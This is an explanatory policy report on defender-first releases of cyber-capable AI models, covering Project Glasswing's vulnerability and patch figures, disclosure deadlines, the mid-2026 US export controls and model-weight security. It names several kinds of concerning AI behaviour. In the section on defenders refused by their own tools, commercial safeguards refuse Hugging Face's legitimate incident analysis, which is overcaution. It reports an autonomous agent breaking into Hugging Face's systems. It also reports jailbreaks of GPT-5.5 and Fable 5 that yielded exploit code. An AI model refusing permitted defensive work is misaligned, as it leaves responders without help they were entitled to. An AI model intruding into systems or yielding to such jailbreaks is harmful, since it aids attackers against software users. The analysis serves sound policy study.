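Project Glasswing is the largest public test of these ideas so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

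Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. If Microsoft repairs Windows, customers without access to the model benefit too, which partly answers the objection that a restricted release leaves most defenders out. The programme's terms initially limited this wider benefit. According to Quartz (2026), partners had to keep their findings within the programme until May, when Anthropic let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers and the public.

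On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because the browser versions differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

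Separately, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The numbers then fell at every step:

| Step | High- or critical-rated findings |
|---|---|
| The model reports a possible flaw | 6,202 |
| People assess it, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is a real flaw | 1,587 (90.6%) |
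| They also confirm that it is high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent without outside assessment because the maintainers had asked for them.

The 90.6 per cent figure covers only findings that people assessed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning from the software company Echo that these were probably not a random sample, so the rest may be less accurate. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. Of 27 published flaws with an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the model had rated eight critical. Independent scorers and maintainers agreed with only one of those eight ratings. For Temporal Server, a program that manages automated workflows, the model said an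 attacker could take control of other users' workflows, but the maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Code alone rarely shows how people have set up a program, so maintainers who worked through the findings in order of the model's ratings would waste some of their time.

### Why so few flaws had a fix

Finding more flaws mostly takes more computing, but fixing them takes people. Anthropic or a security firm first checks whether a fix already exists. The firm then has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report. After that, the maintainers must design and release a patch, and users have to install it. According to Anthropic, a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

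Many of these maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports. Companies fixing their own code worked much faster. During the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy", since almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected the public to trust it.

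Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count: its usual 90-day deadline for fixes had mostly not passed, it overlooked patches that maintainers released without a public advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. It withheld details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would help attackers. As a partial check on its claims, it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Once the details are published, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them, although a match doesn't prove that the flaw was serious.

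Later counts make it possible to test the explanation about the deadline. Anthropic (2026) gives figures for 2 November on its disclosure dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity:

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

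Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The 90-day deadline therefore can't explain most of the shortfall. Missed patches may explain part of it, but the best explanation for the figures is that maintainers were overloaded. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent 3,491 more reports and maintainers released 532 more patches.

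These counts give a rough estimate of μ, the rate at which defenders finish their work in Commey's formula. The number of reported flaws without a patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458 over 0.45 years, averaging about 3,000. The repair rate was therefore about 532 / (3,000 × 0.45), or 0.4 a year, close to the 0.5 in Commey's pessimistic example. At that rate, if an adversary needs six months on average and the public release comes after six months, P would be about 12 per cent.

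The estimate is probably too low for the most serious flaws. By May, maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the reported flaws of high or critical severity but only 6 per cent of all reported flaws. The estimate may also be too low because some reports are false alarms and the backlog may have grown mainly towards the end of the period. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, which may be long before most users install it, so the estimate may overstate how many users are protected.

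VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reports an even harsher result in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and it contained only 7,349 entries, so this count is not directly comparable with the dashboard's 629. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings. That exaggerates the failure, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these candidates as every distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced before anyone checked it. A more useful measure is the share of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had patched, which was about one in eight.

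VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVE-listed flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was overstated. Some of the flaws may never have been useful to attackers, but a successful programme would also produce a low number, since its purpose is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

Anthropic has tried to get around the shortage of reviewers by involving maintainers. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project on request and leaves the maintainers to check the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company had by then reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, was an early user of the scanner. Of the 34 reports he worked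 through, 19 described no vulnerability, six described a flaw of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. The 94.2 per cent validity rate on the November dashboard covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, so these results don't contradict it. But they show how much checking the firms had been doing, which maintainers who use the scanner now have to do themselves.

### Adding people and money for repairs

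Several organisations have tried to increase the capacity to repair flaws. The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June with around 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes it as a shared incident-response team for critical open-source projects, with one standard process for disclosing flaws. A shared team could spare small projects from building their own and reduce duplicate investigations of the same report.

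In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund supports patching, automated scanning and repair, and ways to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. The money comes as credits for using Claude, so it helps most where a model can take over some of the work. Projects that lack people to check patches need reviewers as well as credits.

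The US government's contribution is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July. It is meant to receive AI-assisted vulnerability findings, verify and prioritise them, and send them to defenders in government and critical infrastructure. It could alert organisations such as electricity companies to flaws they need to fix, which early access alone does not do. Commey notes that the White House said intake and prioritisation had begun but gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws or how much harm this prevented.

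Those figures are worth requesting from both Gold Eagle and Daybreak, OpenAI's own programme for defenders. The number of organisations with access and the number of flaws found are easier to publish, but neither measures how many systems became safer. A better measure would be the share of exposed systems that had the fix 30, 90 and 180 days after discovery, for a set of serious flaws.

### How exclusive the head start was

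Glasswing's partners had a model that the public could not use, but other strong models arrived soon afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to Glasswing's partners |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations |
| June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with cyber safeguards, to the public |
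| 21 August | Anthropic lets enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference means little. GPT-5.5 also passed 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

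Schneier also claimed that Mythos Preview was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but his short post gives no data. The institute's tests support this claim for GPT-5.5, but both models did much better than slightly older ones. Mythos Preview also kept some advantage over GPT-5.5. A later version completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, that GPT-5.5 had failed to finish. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Mythos Preview led two tests of building exploits, with GPT-5.5 close behind on most measures.

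OpenAI had put safeguards on GPT-5.5, so its release did not automatically give attackers the full capability. Experts at the AI Security Institute still found a universal jailbreak, a technique that got the model to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Someone able to find such a jailbreak may therefore have had a substitute 16 days after Glasswing began.

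Anthropic took a similar approach to its own public release. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. In June it released Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked cyber work useful for both attack and defence. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic soon disabled customer access after a US export-control directive. Commey defines τ as the date when the public can use the capability in question, so the June release did not necessarily end the window for cyber capabilities. If the safeguards held, most people gained a new general-purpose model but no new tool for hacking or cyber defence.

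The length of the head start therefore depends on the attacker. It may have been about two weeks for someone who could defeat OpenAI's safeguards. For someone limited to open-weight models, it had not ended by the autumn, since none of them matched Mythos Preview across cyber tasks. For simpler work, there may have been no head start. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Attackers were also using AI before these models spread widely. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google had confirmed an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which attackers had used in practice.

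Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic wanted to reach more defenders before then. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so even the enlarged programme covered only a small fraction of them.

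**Shorter deadlines.** By November Anthropic no longer expected its findings to stay private for long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the company will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45, for flaws it reports from January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that, as models improve, other people increasingly find the same bugs. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which is consistent with this, but some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found more than once.

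Commey compares a defender-first window to the delay between discovering a flaw and publishing it. In both, the defender has to finish before a deadline and before somebody else finds the same thing. If flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and patches arrived at a constant rate, maintainers would fix 88 per cent within 30 days. At the rough rate of 0.4 a year calculated from the dashboard, they would fix only 3 per cent. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that already have a patch, which would explain much of the difference.

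The new deadline could put pressure on maintainers to act and warn users earlier. It could also give attackers, including those with no strong model of their own, details of a flaw before anyone has repaired it. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard, and will agree on a timetable with the vendor in those cases. It will keep offering a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where possible, which should shorten the maintainers' work.

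### Defenders refused by their own tools

Defenders with an account may still be unable to use a model when they need it. After an autonomous agent broke into parts of its systems in July, Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, the responders first tried frontier models through commercial services, which refused requests containing the real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control system. The responders finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

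Hugging Face thought the safeguards had mistaken its evidence for an attempted attack, but it didn't name the companies involved. An investigator and an attacker may submit the same code, so a company needs to know who is asking and why to tell them apart. It may not be able to check this quickly during an emergency. By running GLM-5.2 locally, Hugging Face also kept the evidence, which could have revealed weaknesses in its systems, from reaching an outside company.

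The incident illustrates Commey's concern that restrictions can burden defenders more than attackers. OpenAI had been running the agents behind the break-in with reduced safeguards, while the responders faced full ones. But this is a single case, and nobody has published how often commercial models refuse this kind of work, how long it takes to get permission, or how much slower the investigation would have been without GLM-5.2. Commey also cautions that the incident does not show that publicly releasing the attacking model would have prevented the break-in.

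Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models block, but it did not ask companies to remove their safeguards. Commey adds that a provider could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity it has already checked. Access would cover only one incident, with secure logs and a review afterwards. Criminals would try to steal the responders' credentials, so the provider would also have to test the system against theft.

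Anthropic's August expansion took a different approach, which lowers the risk of misuse but limits what defenders can do. A customer who scans code in Claude Security receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot give Mythos 5 other instructions. That suits a company repairing its own software, but it would probably not have helped Hugging Face, whose responders needed to question a model freely about an attack that had already happened. For such cases, Anthropic runs its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for defenders it has vetted. In August, Anthropic planned to add some Mythos-class capabilities to the program.

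### Can a stronger model always defend against a weaker one?

Toner expects a newer model to protect defenders in some cases but not all. Anthropic goes further, saying it aims for Glasswing to help create "a permanent advantage for defenders". The reasoning is that a stronger model should find every flaw a weaker one can, and find it earlier.

This is most plausible when one organisation controls the whole process. Mozilla can search Firefox for flaws, repair them and send the update to its users. Some Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to check new code before release, so some flaws never reach customers. In these cases, an attacker who comes later with a weaker model has fewer flaws to find.

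The argument fails when the defender can't act on what the model finds. Attackers can work from a published fix, as the test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed, so they don't need a model that could have found the flaw by itself. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and in the core of Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. A hospital that takes two months to install updates is exposed to such attacks, no matter how strong a model its software supplier used.

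An attacker may also need only one flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a network has 20 flaws that a weaker model could exploit, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of repair in time. The chance that the defenders repair all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A stronger model raises that chance if it speeds up repairs as well as discovery, but much less if the repairs have to wait for a volunteer, a test of medical equipment or a planned shutdown of a power station.

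The stronger model's advantages are also not always in the skills that defenders lack most. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic designed and ran the test, started each attempt from a known crash, and removed the browser protections that would normally contain an attack. Producing exploits helps defenders show which flaws are dangerous, but they still have to fix those flaws.

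Defenders can do better by using a strong model to reduce the number of flaws attackers can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. Closing off such code protects against all the flaws in it, including ones nobody has found. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access to computers, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, the maintainers changed version 10.6 so that such users could no longer reach about 20 per cent of the code. However strong an attacker's model is, it can't exploit a flaw in the closed-off code without first getting past the login, but servers get this protection only when their owners install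 the new version.

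## Rules, institutions and security standards set early

A defender-first release depends on one company's decision about one model, while a law or security standard can bind every developer, including those that reach the same capability later. But legislatures can take years to pass laws, and agencies need time to hire people who can enforce them. A government that wants rules in place before a capability spreads therefore has to start while it still knows little about the risk.

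### Opportunities that close early

Officials can watch and persuade a few developers more easily than many. In June 2026 the US government obtained restrictions on the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks, by ordering one company and asking the other. It could hardly do the same with fifty developers in a dozen countries.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a more general argument about timing. They consider a period in which AI does so much research that a century of technological progress happens in under ten years. They argue that some opportunities to deal with the resulting problems will disappear before AI systems can help. Other problems, they agree, can be left to future AI systems, which should be better at solving them. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today achieves little if AI will soon search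 much faster.

One reason to act early is that the first rules can become precedents. The norms and laws governments are now setting on autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones countries build later. The last major international agreement on outer space has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so its successor may still be in force when technology is far more advanced.

Another reason to act early is that people and institutions move slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, and very capable AI might not speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives usually keep their posts for years, so whoever holds power when AI advances quickly will probably have gained it beforehand. Institutions can be slow even in emergencies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results,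 possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are equally likely to be first to build AI far more capable than people, and the winner will control all the resources this creates. Each values a share s of those resources at √s, so extra resources matter less the more it already has. If they agree that the winner will keep 80 per cent and give the loser 20, each can expect

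0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.67

Without the agreement, each country can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so both should sign. Once one country has won, it gets 1 by keeping everything or 0.89 by sharing, so it no longer has a reason to agree. These invented numbers illustrate MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning. They admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible, because the winner might break it.

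Rules within a country may also be easier to agree on early. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that stop a single person or small group from using AI to seize the government, but people who later come to expect that power for themselves will have a reason to oppose them. The chance to adopt such rules could end once some people seem likely to win, well before any dangerous capability becomes cheap.

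### The Collingridge dilemma

A rule written early may be a bad one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is still easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

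An early AI law could go wrong in the same way. A law covering only models trained for hacking might have missed Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability apparently came from general skill in coding and reasoning. Mistaken rules can also last as long as good ones, because companies adapt to them and officials build careers on enforcing them.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct once they notice an error. For example, a law could expire unless the legislature renews it, or it could let an agency revise its definitions.

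The dilemma is less severe for a fixed capability than for a technology as a whole. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, tests had already shown the danger, and only a few developers could produce the capability. Officials therefore had both knowledge and control for a time. But open-weight models have trailed frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and few legislatures can go from a first warning to a working agency in that time. To use such a period, a government needs staff, legal powers and sources of information before the period begins.

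### Building capacity before detailed rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build this capacity now and avoid heavy regulation until they know which rules they need. They reject relying on the market, because companies under pressure to release products quickly can spend too little on safety, and outsiders would bear much of the harm. They also reject the precautionary principle, under which governments act decisively against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. That principle offers little guidance about what to regulate when the risks are unclear, and strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight.

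They recommend several early measures:

- reporting requirements that teach officials how to collect and analyse information about frontier systems
- protection for employees who report dangers to the government
- secure channels for sharing information with close allies
- legal definitions that an agency can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute
- the capacity to test models before release
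- voluntary standards for protecting model weights.

Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers paying most of the cost. That is plausible for hiring engineers or opening a secure reporting channel, but less so for mandatory testing before release, which they also include. Rival companies can now release models within weeks of each other, so even a month's review could cause a company to lose its lead.

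They also argue that, if AI may soon change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost any public spending that even slightly improves the outcome is justified. This argument supports a larger budget but doesn't help an agency with twenty qualified people decide what to do first.

Most of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it may miss what security agencies do in secret and credit countries for bodies that do little in practice.

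### The laws now in place

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties.

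The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has it. These providers, including those of open-weight models, must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

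California's SB 53 focuses on transparency. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and secures unreleased weights. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies that train a frontier model but fall below the revenue threshold for large developers have lighter duties.

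New York's RAISE Act shows how an early law, in this case California's, can become a precedent. New York's legislature first passed a bill with its own definitions, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The final act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
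|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10²⁵ FLOP | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Annual revenue | no minimum | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
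| Start | duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Few companies meet these conditions. Gundlach and colleagues assume 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, at which 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $1 billion, though better hardware has since reduced the price. More developers will pass a fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, and distillation may let others reach the same capability while staying below the threshold.

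California's and New York's laws give the states information and a reason to hire specialists, much as Winter and Bullock recommend, but do not require official permission to release a model. The EU went further and has powers over the models themselves. The US federal government had no comparable statute when it decided in June 2026 that a model already on the market was too dangerous.

### The US episode of mid-2026

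President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, officials had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.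 The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

This kind of review could lengthen the adaptation buffer by up to a month if officials warn defenders who can act on the information.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received an order from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United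 States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. Using their technique, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

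Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it wanted its product back. But if the results are correct, the order removed a popular model without restricting the capability that had caused the alarm. It did restrict access to Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities few other models could match.

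On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

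Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

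OpenAI's restriction was less formal. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), the company said it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, would first give access to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with officials. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. The restricted period lasted about two weeks.

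### Leverage without prepared institutions

The episode shows how much power a government can have while only a few domestic companies have a capability. With one letter, the government took a product away within hours from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate. It could not have done this to an open-weight model.

The order's legal basis was much weaker than its practical effect. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule that lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the evidence of that danger real, but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if the customer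 receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would grant authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

When Congress asked about the decision in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, testified that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and pointed to the government's own risk assessments, which he said were the responsibility of CAISI, the testing centre within the Commerce Department. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", a threat that makes the process voluntary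 only in a narrow sense.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that officials without prepared options will either overreact or do nothing. They add that if a developer finds a dangerous biological ability in its own model and no law requires it to tell anyone, what happened in June gives it a reason to stay silent. Officials would then lose the early warning they need to prepare. A reporting duty with penalties would reduce this problem, and so would a predictable response to companies that report.

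They think Mythos was a comparatively easy case, because large software companies may have needed only a few weeks of early access to patch important flaws. The repair figures from Project Glasswing suggest this was too optimistic for volunteer projects. But their comparison still holds, since biological defences take far longer to prepare. They want CAISI to expand now and to develop tests for open models on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. If it doesn't, they expect security agencies to persuade political leaders that banning such models is the only choice.

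The government lacked, among other things, an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After the order, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first, because weaker models could do the same work. An agency with its own published scale could have asked for tests comparing the model with weaker ones before acting. But it would need its own staff to run them, because the company under investigation has an interest in the results.

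The order of 2 June was meant to create a more regular process. Researchers at IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed it as a start on the institutions that more advanced AI will require. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps. The order leaves officials to define its main term, "covered frontier model". It relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the vulnerability clearinghouse it was supposed to lead. The review does not cover developers that decline to take part.

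Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and later coverage. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October and calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor a company has to disclose the outcome of a review, or even that one took place. OpenAI did say it had submitted its Astra model.

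Keeping test questions secret is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers or let developers train for the test, but keeping the rules secret is harder to defend. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) compares AI with older export controls, under which the government published the encryption key length or computer performance that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants public thresholds, fixed deadlines and clear outcomes for AI as well. Without these, a developer cannot tell whether it has met a standard or is only on good terms with the White House.

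The framework may also exempt open-source models, which are the hardest to control because nobody can recall them after release. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports this exemption, citing Axios. If so, the government will review only models that developers can still withdraw. Those reviews could still give defenders an early warning, but they would not delay open releases.

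### Protecting model weights before someone steals them

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the developer's safeguards, the government's review and the list of trusted partners. Better security cannot recover a stolen copy, so a developer needs it before the model is valuable enough to attract serious attackers, which in practice means before training ends.

The research organisation RAND published the best-known scale for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to resist:

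| Security level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | A hundred experts for a year, up to $10 million |
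| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts for years, up to $1 billion |

A company's security level affects who gets a capability and when. A company at level 3 should be able to keep its weights from most criminals but not from a determined state. This could delay ordinary criminals' access to the capability even if a rival government already has it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this degree of protection.

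To reach a higher level of security, developers can keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer employees reach them, require two people to approve sensitive actions and encrypt the weights even while a chip is using them. Because the weights are so large, developers can also slow theft by limiting how much data their servers send out. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and its servers can send out at most 2 gigabytes a day, an intruder who used the entire connection would need 500 days to copy them. Customers might not notice such a limit, because a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes. The defence would fail if the intruder found an unmonitored route, carried out a storage device or bribed someone to change the limit.

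Some of these measures take years. RAND concluded in 2024 that the highest level of security was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies. Data centres are also hard to change after construction. A developer that puts off this work until it has a model that a state would want to steal may therefore have to choose between using the model without enough protection and not using it.

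Developers' public claims about security are hard to compare with RAND's levels. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard, which includes limits on outgoing data. It was meant to stop criminal groups and similar attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. In their June 2026 announcements of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Anthropic and OpenAI described their safeguards against misuse in detail, but neither said which attackers it could stop from stealing its model weights.

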